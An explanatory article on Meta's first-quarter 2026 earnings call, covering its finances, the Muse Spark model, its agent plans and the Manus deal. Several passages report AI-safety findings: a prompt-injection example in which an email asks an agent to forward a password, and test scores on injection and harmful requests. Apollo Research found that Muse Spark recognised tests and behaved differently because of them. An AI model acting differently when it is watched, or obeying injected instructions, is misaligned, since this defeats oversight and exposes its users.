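# Meta's first-quarter 2026 earnings call: its AI agents, its spending plans and how investors reacted

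## What did Meta report in April 2026, and what led up to it?

On 29 April 2026, Meta Platforms, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, reported that its revenue had grown by a third in the first quarter. Mark Zuckerberg, its founder and chief executive, and Susan Li, its chief financial officer, presented the results to investors on a conference call that afternoon. Zuckerberg spent most of his opening remarks on artificial intelligence and said Meta was building two AI agents, one for individuals and one for businesses, on a new family of models called Muse. Meta also raised its forecast of capital spending for 2026 to between $125 billion and $145 billion, and its shares fell almost 9% the next day.

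An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a web browser or an email account, while a chat assistant mostly just answers questions. If a traveler asks about flights to Lisbon, an assistant lists some, but an agent could also check the fares against the traveler's calendar, book a seat, and look for another if the airline cancelled. Zuckerberg made the same distinction in Meta's *First Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), where he said the company aimed to move beyond Meta AI, its chat assistant, to agents that "work day and night" on a person's goals. Li connected the agents to Meta's spending, telling investors that the most important use of the new data centers would be inference, which means running a trained model to serve users, in this case billions of them.

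### The financial terms

An earnings call is a conference call in which a listed company's executives present the quarter's results and answer analysts' questions. US law requires a quarterly filing, the Form 10-Q, but not a call. Companies hold one partly because it lets management put the numbers in context before anyone else does, according to *What Is Earnings Season?* by FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms. Analysts publish estimates beforehand, and the average is called the consensus. If the consensus is $1.00 of profit per share and the company reports $1.10, it has beaten the consensus by 10%, but its shares may still fall if its outlook disappoints investors.

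That outlook is called guidance, a company's published forecast of its revenue, expenses or capital spending, usually given as a range. In January 2026, Meta's guidance for first-quarter revenue was $53.5-56.5 billion. Actual revenue was $56.31 billion, close to the top of that range.

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on long-lived assets such as data centers and servers. Depreciation is the share of an asset's cost that a company deducts from its profit each year of the asset's useful life. Since the start of 2025, Meta has assumed a useful life of 5.5 years for certain servers and network equipment. If a company buys $110 million of servers with that useful life, its cash falls by $110 million when it pays the supplier, but its profit falls by only $20 million a year.

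This delay explains how Meta could add $10 billion to its capex forecast in April without changing its forecast of total expenses, which stayed at $162-169 billion. If the entire $10 billion went on servers that came into use in the middle of the year, depreciation in 2026 would rise by about $0.9 billion, which fits within the forecast's $7 billion range. The other $9 billion or so would be recorded as depreciation in later years.

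Free cash flow is cash from operations minus capex, so capex reduces it as soon as the money is spent. If the company in the example takes in $150 million of cash from its operations in the year it buys the servers, its free cash flow that year is $40 million. Meta also subtracts the principal it pays on finance leases, which work much like buying equipment in installments, because it needs the equipment whichever way it pays. Its free cash flow for the first quarter was $32.23 billion − $19.00 billion − $0.84 billion = $12.39 billion. Accounting rules do not define free cash flow, so another company's figure may not be comparable.

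### From Llama 4 to the January call

Meta began this period behind its rivals in AI. Its Llama 4 models had fallen short of expectations in 2025, critics had accused it of publishing misleading benchmark figures for them, and it kept postponing the largest one, Behemoth (Fortune, 2025). Zuckerberg reorganized the work in a staff memo on 30 June 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Zuckerberg Debuts Meta ‘Superintelligence’ Group, More Hires* (2025). The memo, which Fortune (2025) published, put the Llama teams, the AI product teams and FAIR, Meta's long-standing research group, into a single division called Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), along with a new lab for the next generation of models.

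Alexandr Wang, until then chief executive of the data-labeling company Scale AI, became Meta's chief AI officer and the head of MSL. Nat Friedman, who had run the code-hosting site GitHub, took charge of AI products and applied research. As part of the deal to hire Wang, Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI for a minority stake. The memo listed eleven more recruits, most of them from OpenAI and Google, and set a target for the new lab to reach the frontier "in the next year or so."

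A month later, on 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg published Meta's one-page letter *Personal Superintelligence*. On the earnings call that day, he defined superintelligence as AI that "surpasses human intelligence in every way" (Meta, *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call*, 2025). "Personal" meant that individuals would direct such a system toward their own goals. Zuckerberg wrote that others in the industry instead wanted to direct superintelligence centrally toward automating all valuable work.

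The letter did not describe an agent. Its only concrete product prediction was that glasses and similar devices would become people's main computers. AI for businesses came up only on the call, where Zuckerberg predicted that every business would have an AI just as it has an email address, and mentioned tests in a number of countries. In April 2026 he told investors that Meta had focused on personal and business agents since he first wrote about the vision, but the 2025 documents only partly support that account. Meta was also using the term "personal superintelligence" more modestly by then. Li, answering an analyst in April, used it roughly as a synonym for a consumer agent that helps people get things done, which is much less than surpassing humans in every way.

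Meta's spending plans also grew. In July 2025 its finance chief warned of "another year of similarly significant CapEx $ growth in 2026" (Fortune, 2025). Capex rose by $33 billion in 2025, to $72.22 billion. Another increase of that size would have brought 2026 capex to about $105 billion, but Meta (2026) forecast $115-135 billion when it released its annual results on 28 January. It attributed the growth to MSL and its core business, and still expected operating income in 2026 to exceed the $83.28 billion of 2025.

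Investors got much less detail about what the money would produce. In Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026), Zuckerberg promised that Meta would start shipping new models and products "over the coming months." He expected the first models to be good, but thought their main value would be to show how fast the lab was improving. He also expected some successes with the products by the end of the year, but apologized in advance that his answers might be "somewhat unfulfilling." When JPMorgan analyst Doug Anmuth asked about the path to a frontier model, he got no concrete answer. Sharon Goldman's Fortune article *Meta beats on Q4 revenue* (2026) described Meta as racing to catch up with Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

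Zuckerberg kept his promise about models. MSL released its first model, Muse Spark, in April, about ten months after the memo, so on the April call he could point to a released MSL model, which he could not do in January.

### The first-quarter results

The figures below come from Meta's (2026) press release on the quarter. The 2025 capex figure and the growth rates for capex, free cash flow and the last row are calculated from its tables.

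| | Q1 2026 | Q1 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $56.31 billion | $42.31 billion | +33% (+29% at constant currency) |
| Costs and expenses | $33.44 billion | $24.76 billion | +35% |
| Income from operations | $22.87 billion | $17.56 billion | +30% |
| Operating margin | 41% | 41% | |
| Capital expenditure | $19.84 billion | $13.69 billion | +45% |
| Free cash flow | $12.39 billion | $10.33 billion | +20% |
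| Net income | $26.77 billion | $16.64 billion | +61% |
| Diluted earnings per share | $10.44 | $6.43 | +62% |
| The same without the tax benefit | $7.31 | $6.43 | +14% |

Almost 98% of the revenue came from advertising. Meta showed 19% more ads than a year earlier and charged 12% more for the average ad, which together raised ad revenue by 33% (1.19 × 1.12 = 1.33). Part of that growth came from the weaker dollar. When Meta converts this year's foreign revenue at last year's exchange rates, the total is $1.75 billion lower and growth is 29%, still faster than the 22% for 2025 as a whole on the same measure.

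Operating margin is income from operations divided by revenue. Meta reported 41% in both years, but to one decimal place the margin fell from 41.5% to 40.6% because expenses grew slightly faster than revenue. Li said expenses grew mainly because of infrastructure and pay, particularly for the AI specialists Meta had hired over the past year. Research and development expenses, which include much of this spending, rose 46% to $17.70 billion. Depreciation and amortization (amortization is the equivalent charge for intangible assets) rose from $3.9 billion to $6.0 billion, as equipment from earlier spending began to reduce profit.

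### The tax benefit

Net income rose 61%, but that figure is misleading because it includes a one-off income tax benefit of $8.03 billion, unrelated to the business's performance that quarter.

The benefit goes back to the third quarter of 2025, when the One Big Beautiful Bill Act changed US tax law. Meta recorded a noncash charge of $15.93 billion because it no longer expected to get the full value of tax relief it had on its books. In February 2026, the US Treasury issued new guidance on the corporate alternative minimum tax, which sets a floor under what very large companies pay. Pinner (2026) reported in *Meta Made $8B From Treasury Guidance On Minimum Tax* that the guidance let companies reduce the base of the minimum tax using research costs they had earlier spread over several years. Meta could therefore reverse about half of the 2025 charge. It did not receive a refund on that scale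 during the quarter, and paid $541 million in net income taxes, slightly more than in the same quarter a year earlier.

The adjustment takes a few lines of arithmetic. Meta earned $21.75 billion before tax. Its accounts show a tax bill of minus $5.02 billion, in other words a credit, which is how net income came out higher than income before tax. Take away the $8.03 billion benefit and the credit becomes a bill of $3.01 billion, or 14% of pre-tax income, within the 13-16% that Meta had forecast for the year. Net income drops to $18.74 billion. Spread over 2.564 billion diluted shares (a count that includes shares employees may still receive), the benefit was worth $3.13 a share:

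$10.44 − $3.13 = $7.31

Against $6.43 a year earlier, that is growth of about 14%.

The 14% increase was smaller than the 30% rise in operating income for two reasons. First, interest and other income swung from a gain of $0.83 billion to a loss of $1.12 billion, which Li attributed to unrealized losses on Meta's stakes in other companies. As a result, income before tax rose only 18%. Second, the tax rate, excluding the tax benefit, rose to 14% from 9%.

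Some of the coverage on the day mishandled the tax benefit. SiliconANGLE's *Meta shares drop after-hours as capex guidance overshadows earnings beat* (2026) gave the correct adjusted earnings of $7.31 a share but said the benefit had "inflated" revenue. A tax benefit cannot affect revenue, which is what customers pay, before any expense or tax. Advertising, Meta's other app revenue and its headset and glasses business account for the full $56.31 billion. Associated Press's *Meta beats revenue expectations, boosts capital spending forecast for 2026* (2026) compared the unadjusted $10.44 a share with analysts' consensus of $6.67 and did not mention the benefit. A reader would conclude that Meta beat the consensus by 57%, but on the adjusted figure it did so by 64 cents a share, or about 10%.

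## What was Muse Spark, and how capable was it?

Muse Spark is a language model that Meta released on 8 April 2026, three weeks before the earnings call. It is the first of the models meant to run Meta's agents. It takes in text and images, answers in text, and can use tools such as web search. Meta's launch post, *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), described it as a reasoning model, meaning it works through intermediate steps before it answers.

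Those steps use computing power, which adds up for a company that wants to serve billions of people. Meta trained the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct solutions, and subtracted a penalty for long reasoning. On some tests, the model first improved by reasoning for longer, then learned to solve the problems with far fewer tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and then improved further by lengthening its reasoning again. Outside measurements also suggest that it used relatively few tokens. *Muse Spark* (2026), a report by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, to which Meta gave early access, found that the model used 58 million output tokens for the full set of tests. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro used about the same number, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 used 120 million and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 used 157 million.

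For harder problems, Meta announced Contemplating mode, in which several agents work on a problem in parallel and combine their reasoning without making the user wait much longer. Meta reported that this mode scored 58% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many disciplines. Artificial Analysis measured 39.9% for the ordinary model, though the test settings may have differed. Meta was still rolling out Contemplating mode in April, so the lower figure better reflects what most people used that month.

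### A closed model

Meta had released the weights of its Llama models, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone could download them and run the models on their own machines. It kept Muse Spark's weights to itself, a change that Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called a pivot. People could use Muse Spark for free in the Meta AI app and on its website, and a few selected developers got a private preview of the API, the interface that lets other software call the model. Independent testers therefore depended on access that Meta granted.

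Zuckerberg wrote on Threads that the Muse family would still include new open-source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Six months later, Meta published the weights of one with 816 billion parameters, as it announced in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

Meta had also rebuilt its training methods. It said the new methods could match the performance of Llama 4 Maverick, its previous model, with less than a tenth of the computing power. Its researchers got that figure by training a series of small models, fitting a curve relating computing power to performance, and using the curve to estimate how much computing power a given level of performance would require. The comparison is Meta's own and measures the efficiency of its training methods, not the quality of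 the finished model.

### Launch scores

Muse Spark scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher. Llama 4 Maverick had scored 18 a year earlier. Some of the increase is because Maverick did not reason before answering, but it is still a large gain for a lab's first release.

Muse Spark was strongest with images. It scored 80.5% on MMMU-Pro, a test of questions about pictures and diagrams, second only to Gemini 3.1 Pro at 82.4%. Artificial Analysis wrote that its agentic performance "does not stand out." On GDPval-AA, which rates models on real-world work tasks, Muse Spark scored 1,427, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1,320 but behind GPT-5.4 at 1,676 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic's cheaper model, at 1,648. If the points work like chess ratings, the 249-point gap with GPT-5.4 means that Muse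 Spark's work would beat GPT-5.4's about one time in five.

Meta published more detailed comparisons in its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026), dated the day before the earnings call. The table shows five of the report's tests that are relevant to coding and agents. Lower scores are better in the last two.

| Test | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
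| Terminal-Bench 2.0: tasks done through a command line | 59.0% | 75.1% | 65.4% | 68.7% |
| MLE-bench: medals in 30 machine learning contests | 15.8% | 18.6% | 52.0% | 40.7% |
| AIRS-Bench: AI research, where 1 equals the best published human results | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| AgentHarm: harmful multi-step requests carried out | 26.0% | 10.2% | 8.2% | 21.6% |
| AgentDojo: successful prompt injections | 11.7% | 2.0% | 0.2% | 3.0% |

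Muse Spark came last in every row. The MLE-bench gap is probably exaggerated, because Meta found signs that Claude and Gemini had recalled winning solutions from their training data. But Muse Spark had up to 24 hours for each MLE-bench contest and on average submitted its final answer after just under four, which is too early for an agent that is supposed to pursue someone's goals overnight.

AgentDojo tests an agent's resistance to prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material the agent will read, such as an email asking it to forward the user's password. Meta pointed out that most of these attacks need an agent with access to a user's outside accounts, which Meta AI did not offer in that form in April, and described the tests as a baseline for later products. The result matters because a personal agent would need that access. Muse Spark did better in a test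 of agents and cyberattacks, where it carried out only 2.4% of harmful requests, the lowest rate of the four models.

### "World-class" or "in the pack"?

On the call, Zuckerberg said Muse Spark had made Meta AI "a world-class assistant" that led in several areas, including visual understanding, health, shopping, social content, local information and creating games. Susan Li was more modest on Meta's *First Quarter 2026 Results Follow Up Call* (2026), held the same day. She told Rich Greenfield of LightShed Partners that the model had "caught us up to being in the pack," but that Meta still had most of the way to go and she hoped future models would bring it closer to the frontier.

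Li's account fits the scores better, since fourth place overall, with weak results on agents, puts Muse Spark in the pack. A Meta executive had already conceded at launch that the model was not a new state of the art, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026), and the company acknowledged a gap in coding.

Some claims on Zuckerberg's list are better supported than others, and health is the easiest to defend. Meta worked with more than 1,000 physicians on the training data, and *Life After Llama*, an article on the release, reports that the model led some health and multimodal benchmarks. The model placed second on MMMU-Pro, so "near the top" would have been safer than "leads" for visual understanding. Meta's launch post gave no scores for shopping, social content or local information, and supported the claim about games only with examples such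 as a playable sudoku. Li said it was still early for the shopping mode, which Meta offered only in the US, in the standalone app and on the website.

A good model also does not guarantee a good assistant. Greenfield complained that Meta AI could not yet draw on what people do across Meta's apps, although Meta had said the new model was designed for that, and he called its Gmail connection "very rudimentary" compared with those of rivals. Li did not dispute either point and replied that Meta was very early in building the models into its products.

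### Use of Meta AI after the upgrade

Li gave investors one statistic on usage, a "double-digit" percentage rise in sessions per user after Meta moved its assistant to Muse Spark. She also said that engagement gains in tests before the launch had grown with each new version of the model. Zuckerberg said that use had increased by a large amount and that the app had stayed near the top of the app stores.

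"Double-digit" could mean anything from 10% to 99%, and Li did not give the number of users, the total number of sessions or the length of the period. The data covered three weeks at most, too short a time to show whether people would keep coming back after the novelty wore off. Average sessions per user can also rise while total use falls. Suppose five people open an app once a week and five others open it five times, for a total of 30 sessions, or 3 per person. If two of the occasional users leave, the total falls to 28, but the average rises 17% to 3.5 even though the app has lost a fifth of its users.

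Zuckerberg's remark makes it unlikely that total use fell, but he gave no figure. The app-store ranking may partly reflect Meta's own promotion. Stephen Ju, an analyst at UBS, said on the follow-up call that he was seeing more prominent prompts in his Instagram feed to download Meta AI. The upgrade probably got people to use the assistant more often, but investors could not tell how many people did so or whether Meta AI was gaining on its competitors.

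### Self-improvement and coding

Ross Sandler of Barclays asked whether the lab would stay with consumer products or follow competitors into writing code and "recursive self-improvement," in which each version of an AI helps build a better one. Zuckerberg answered that self-improvement was one of the lab's two main goals, alongside agents.

He argued that a company can't build a leading AI product without a leading model, and that in the future no model will lead unless it can improve itself. Models can still learn from people today, he said, but at some point further progress will have to come from the models themselves. He called self-improvement "table stakes," meaning that every leading lab needs it just to take part.

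Neither step is certain. Earlier in the call, Zuckerberg had told another analyst that Meta's product teams built prototypes with older models and other companies' APIs before Muse Spark was ready, so a company can at least begin a product on someone else's model. He wanted Meta to have its own models so it could bring such products to scale. The second step is a forecast, and he gave no date and no evidence that human researchers were close to running out of improvements.

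Zuckerberg then separated self-improvement from coding. "I actually think people conflate coding with self-improvement more than they should," he said, describing coding as one of several ingredients without naming the others. Meta's safety report gives some idea of the others. It covers software engineering, machine learning engineering (preparing data, training models and running experiments) and complete research projects, from the first idea to the analysis of results. The scores support Zuckerberg's distinction. GPT-5.4 had the best result of the four models on Terminal-Bench but won medals in fewer than a fifth of the machine learning contests. Still, if coding is an ingredient, self-improvement requires it, and coding was one of Muse Spark's acknowledged weaknesses.

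The distinction also explains why developer tools were not Meta's main focus. A lab can use a model's coding ability to speed up its own research without selling a coding product. Zuckerberg said he had nothing against an API or coding tools, but that Meta wanted self-improvement to make better agents for people and businesses. On 9 July, however, Meta launched Muse Spark 1.1 and opened a public API. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* described major gains in coding and tool use. According to *Meta Sparks A Price War*, this was the first time Meta had charged for access to its models.

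Zuckerberg presented self-improvement only as a competitive necessity, but Meta's safety report treats it as a potential danger. If AI automated AI research, new capabilities could appear faster than Meta could test for them, and the company might release a dangerous model without knowing it. The report acknowledges that faster research could also improve safety testing.

Meta concluded that Muse Spark was not close to causing this problem. The model solved 42.9% of a set of programming tasks that take a human professional more than an hour, below the threshold of about 50% at which Meta would consider the necessary engineering skill present. It scored 15.8% on MLE-bench, where the threshold was 60%. So in April the model lacked the ability that Zuckerberg considered essential, and Meta's safety case rested partly on this. Meta will be less able to rely on this argument as the lab makes progress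 on self-improvement.

It would then have to rely more on tests of how its models behave, which may be less reliable when a model recognizes that it is being tested. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization that tested a version of Muse Spark shortly before launch, found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen in any model. In its written reasoning, the model often identified a scenario as a test and gave that as a reason to behave honestly. Meta's follow-up found that this awareness affected behavior in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous capabilities, and the company went ahead with the release.

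### Later Muse models

Meta soon followed with Muse Spark 1.2 in August and 1.3 on 2 September, shortly before the personal agent came out. The strongest version of 1.3, then in limited preview, scored 62 on the index, behind only Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026). It also ranked first on a test of agents in banking, a clear improvement since April. On 12 October Meta introduced two larger models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which it trained at its Prometheus data center, according to its *Muse Wonder* (2026). Muse Ember, a small model for routine agent work, came out in November. It scored 36 on the index at $0.14 per task, while Muse Wonder scored 44 at $6.95, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026).

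These scores can't be compared with the 52 from April, because Artificial Analysis has since changed the tests in its index. Muse Spark 1.3 scored 62 in September and later 37, although the model hadn't changed. Rankings from the same point in time are more useful. At its launch in October, Muse Wonder Full scored 56, level with Claude Sonnet 5.5, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53 (Chen, 2026, *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released stronger models in November, which left Meta's best model close behind the leaders and much nearer to them than Llama 4 had been.

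## Which agents did Zuckerberg say Meta was building?

On the April call, Zuckerberg described the personal agent and the business agent in about a sentence each. According to Meta's transcript, the personal agent would help people "achieve the diverse goals in their lives," and his examples included health, learning, relationships and careers. The business agent would help entrepreneurs and companies use tools from Meta and other companies to find new customers and serve existing ones.

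In answers to analysts, Zuckerberg said he wanted a product that learns what someone is trying to do, works on it on its own, and checks back in. To work "day and night," as he put it, the agent would have to remember the goal for days or weeks and use the person's accounts during that time.

Zuckerberg described some overlap between the two agents. He said many people's personal goals are commercial, such as building a website or selling something they have made, so someone who sells candles from home might use both. He predicted "a massive increase in entrepreneurship" as a result, but did not estimate its size or give evidence for it.

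### How the two agents would deal with each other

Zuckerberg said the personal and business agents would together form an ecosystem. Li told Eric Sheridan of Goldman Sachs that Meta wanted the agents to interact and create a "thriving commerce ecosystem" on its platform. Neither gave an example of agents interacting, so the following one is invented.

Ana needs waterproof hiking boots by Friday and will pay up to $120 in total. Her personal agent has her shoe size from an earlier order. It finds a small shop on Instagram and messages the shop's business agent to ask whether the boots come in her size, what they cost and when they would arrive. The business agent checks the stock list and the courier's schedule, then replies that one pair is left at $112, plus $12 for delivery on Thursday. The $124 total is over Ana's limit, so her agent asks for a discount. The owner lets the business agent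 take up to 5% off, so it offers the boots for $107, or $119 with delivery. Ana's agent asks her to approve the payment, and she does.

Even for this small purchase, Ana's agent needs her size, budget and address, and a way to pay. The shop's agent needs live stock figures and the owner's rules on discounts; without them it could only repeat what is on the product page. Ana and the shop also each benefit from hiding their price limit from the other. Meta would run both agents while earning nearly all its revenue from businesses that advertise, which gives it a reason to favor the shop. Neither Zuckerberg nor Li discussed how Meta would handle that conflict.

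Ana's agent is also exposed to prompt injections, because it has to read whatever the shop's agent sends. Muse Spark had resisted such attacks poorly in Meta's own test.

### What existed in April

Li said that agents dealing with each other was "a little bit further out." The two calls showed that other parts of the plan were already in use.

| Product | Purpose | Status on 29 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
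| Business AIs | Answer customers' messages for a business | In use on WhatsApp and Messenger in some countries, free for most businesses |
| Meta AI business assistant | Helps advertisers with account problems and campaigns | Available to all eligible advertisers |
| Ads AI connectors | Link an advertiser's account to an AI agent | Open beta, new that week |
| Personal agent | Pursues an individual's goals | In development, no launch date |
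| Deals between personal and business agents | Let the two arrange purchases | Planned |

Meta called the early version of its business agent Business AI. Li said Business AIs were handling more than 10 million conversations a week, up from 1 million at the start of the year. Some of the growth presumably came from new markets, because during the quarter Meta extended the service on WhatsApp to small and medium-sized businesses across Latin America and Indonesia, and on Messenger in Asia-Pacific.

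Ten million conversations a week is still a small number for Meta. About 3.56 billion people used at least one of its apps each day in March, or roughly 350 people for each weekly Business AI conversation. Li did not say how many businesses used the service, how many conversations ended in a sale, or how often an employee had to step in. A program that only answers questions about opening hours could produce the same total, so the figure is better evidence of demand for automated replies than of a working agent. That demand is also for a service most businesses get free, and Li said Meta would work out how to charge later.

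Meta's ads AI connectors let advertisers or their agencies link an ad account directly to an AI agent, which could then analyze and adjust campaigns. Advertisers could already manage campaigns with their own software through Meta's Marketing API, but that takes programming. With a connector, a bakery owner might ask the agent why last week's ad brought in fewer orders, then tell it to move $50 to a better one. Li said people could do this with the tools they were already using, so the agent did not have to be Meta's. Meta still gets paid for the ad when another company's agent buys it.

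The personal agent was much further from release, and Zuckerberg gave no timeline for it, as Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is working on AI agents* reported. When Justin Post of Bank of America asked what products to expect over the next nine months, Zuckerberg said he did not want to give away competitively sensitive information and cared more about quality than about hitting a date. Ron Josey of Citigroup asked whether the agent was a short-term or medium-term goal. Zuckerberg said there would be short-term versions and called 2026 "a key period" for establishing agents as the way people use AI.

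More details leaked about a week later, when Mann reported in *Meta Is Building an AI Agent Called ‘Hatch’* that Meta was still training the agent and hoped to start internal testing by the end of June. Meta modeled Hatch on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people install on their own computers. Meta had tried Hatch on simulated versions of DoorDash, Reddit and Outlook, and also intended it to shop on Instagram, according to Engadget's *Meta's AI agent plans reportedly include an OpenClaw competitor*. So the personal agent was probably not ready even for Meta's own staff when Zuckerberg described it to investors. Meta released it in September as Muse, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026).

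### The advantages Meta claimed

On the follow-up call, Li gave her fullest explanation of why people would choose Meta's agent over one from Google or OpenAI. She was replying to Rich Greenfield, who complained that Meta AI did not draw on people's activity in Meta's apps and that its Gmail link was rudimentary. Those complaints matter more for an agent than for a chat assistant, because an agent can do little on a user's behalf without information about them. Greenfield wanted to know when Meta AI would understand what someone does on Instagram, where they have been and who their Facebook friends are. "If it's built for that, what's stopping you from enabling that?" he asked.

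Li did not say what was stopping it. According to Meta's transcript, she had no launches to announce but listed three advantages she thought Meta had over its rivals.

Li first cited the social graph, Meta's record of who knows whom, and its data on what people follow and engage with. She expected this to make Meta's agents more personal than "generic" assistants. Meta has the data, but Greenfield argued that its assistant was not using it. The data may also be the wrong kind for many errands. Instagram activity might help an agent pick a birthday present, but flight confirmations and dentist's reminders usually arrive by email, so the weak Gmail link was a serious gap.

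Earlier on the call, Li said ad targeting in WhatsApp would be less precise for people who had not linked their account to Meta's other apps, because Meta has limited information about them. She was talking about ads, but an agent in WhatsApp would presumably have the same problem.

WhatsApp is central to the second advantage she claimed for Meta. She called messaging a natural place to use agents, because people already make plans and deal with businesses there. This is the best supported of the three advantages, since Business AIs were already handling millions of conversations with customers. But putting agents in messaging apps is not unique to Meta. Manus, an AI start-up that Meta had bought in December, launched personal agents in messaging apps in February and put them on Telegram, a WhatsApp competitor, according to ChinaTechNews' *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal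 of $2bn deal* (2026).

Li argued that Meta's smart glasses were the best device for using an agent because they leave the hands free and respond in real time. She expected the agent to become proactive eventually, and Zuckerberg imagined one that stays with the wearer all day and helps them remember things. He said the number of people using the glasses daily had tripled in a year, but he didn't give the number. The division that sells the glasses and headsets had revenue of $402 million in the quarter, 0.7% of Meta's total, so in April the glasses gave Meta an advantage with only a small fraction of the billions of people Zuckerberg wanted to reach.

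Zuckerberg argued more broadly on the main call that agents get better when one company optimizes the infrastructure, models and products together, and he used this to justify Meta's spending on all three. The argument is reasonable, but it does not set Meta apart from Google, which also builds its own chips and models and owns Gmail.

### Manus

Meta had also tried to buy an AI agent company, Manus. Manus was founded in Wuhan and Beijing and became famous in March 2025, when it presented what it called the world's first general AI agent, able to do market research, write code and analyze data by itself. That summer it moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore and closed its Chinese operations, according to *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), an analysis by the law firm O'Melveny.

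Meta announced its acquisition of Manus at the end of December. Fortune (2025) reported that the price was about $2 billion and that a Meta spokesperson promised there would be no continuing Chinese ownership. Manus said it had produced more than 147 trillion tokens and 80 million virtual computers. A virtual computer is an isolated portion of a server where an agent can open a browser and run programs, so Manus had already operated the kind of infrastructure that a mass-market agent needs.

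The Chinese government objected almost at once. On 8 January a commerce ministry spokesperson said several departments would look into the deal, according to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026). The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* reported that two of Manus's founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, had been unable to leave China since March. On 27 April, two days before the earnings call, China's National Development and Reform Commission prohibited foreign investment in Manus and told the parties to withdraw from the deal.

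The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons. O'Melveny inferred its legal basis from the office that issued it, which reviews foreign investment for national security threats under rules from 2021. Those rules cover "key technologies," a term broad enough to include AI, and China had never before used them to undo a completed deal. China had other laws it could have used, but its controls on technology exports and data transfers do not let regulators reverse a change of ownership, and a competition case would have required evidence and published reasons. The order also referred to the Manus "project" instead of naming a company, which O'Melveny read as a sign that moving to Singapore had not put Manus beyond China's reach.

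Meta said the deal "complied fully with applicable law" and that it expected an appropriate resolution, according to MLex's *China orders Meta to unwind Manus deal amid tech transfer concerns* (2026). On the earnings call, Doug Anmuth of JPMorgan asked Zuckerberg how important Manus was to Meta's agents. Li answered instead, saying only that Meta was "still working through the details." On the follow-up call, Nick Jones of BNP Paribas asked whether Meta would buy something else to fill the gap. Li replied that Meta had a lot of confidence in its plans for agents, but she did not mention any further purchases.

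Separating the companies took about four months, partly because Meta had already absorbed Manus's operations. Stan (2026) reported in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* that by June, Meta had cut off Manus's access to its data systems and told staff to phase out Manus's product. Early investors including Tencent planned to buy the company back for $2 billion, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). In August, Manus warned that some users might lose data, and on 1 September it announced that it was independent again under its founders. Its ownership was still unresolved, and Tencent might become the largest shareholder, according to China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026).

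When Meta lost Manus, it lost a working agent and the team behind it while its own personal agent was still in training. Meta still went ahead with its plan and released its own agent a week after Manus announced its independence, though nobody outside the company can say whether that agent would have come sooner or worked better with Manus's help. The $2 billion was a small sum for Meta, less than 2% of its planned capex for 2026. Meta also had other acquisitions to draw on. Ross Sandler of Barclays mentioned on the call that it had recently bought Dreamer, which makes consumer agents.

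### Amplifying people or replacing them

Zuckerberg said the agents reflected a view of AI that few others in the industry shared. He told investors that many people in the industry talk about AI replacing people, but he expected it to "amplify" people's ability to do what they want. "People will be more important in the future, not less," he said. He returned to this theme when Ken Gawrelski of Wells Fargo asked about shopping, replying that some people want to cure diseases and a lot of people want to find the right shirt for their daughter. He repeated the complaint about centralized automation from his 2025 letter, saying he heard no other lab talk about building an AI that was really good at shopping.

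Six days before the call, Meta confirmed that it would lay off 10% of its staff in May (Ruwitch, 2026, *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff*). Youssef Squali of Truist Securities asked how much of the layoff was due to AI making people more efficient. Li did not say how much. She said Meta did not know what its ideal size would be, and that it leaned toward using AI tools to build more products than it otherwise would have.

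Zuckerberg was blunter with employees the next day, when he told them that Meta had two major costs, computing infrastructure and people, and that spending more on one left less for the other, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Meta employees the layoffs are about capex, not AI productivity*. By that account, the layoffs don't contradict what he told investors, because Meta was cutting jobs to pay for AI, not because AI had taken over the work.

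Zuckerberg also said that one or two people at Meta were increasingly building in a week what would once have taken dozens of people months, and that he wanted teams no bigger than they needed to be. Whether this eliminates jobs depends on how much more Meta wants to build. If two people can do a project that used to take 30, Meta needs 15 times as many worthwhile projects to keep everyone busy. Zuckerberg expected Meta to build many more things, but he was cutting jobs before it had done so.

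The business agent raises the same question for Meta's customers. A shopkeeper who used to answer messages at midnight no longer has to, which fits Zuckerberg's description. A retailer with 50 customer service workers may decide it needs only 20. Meta can design the agent to help people, but the businesses that use it will decide what happens to their staff.

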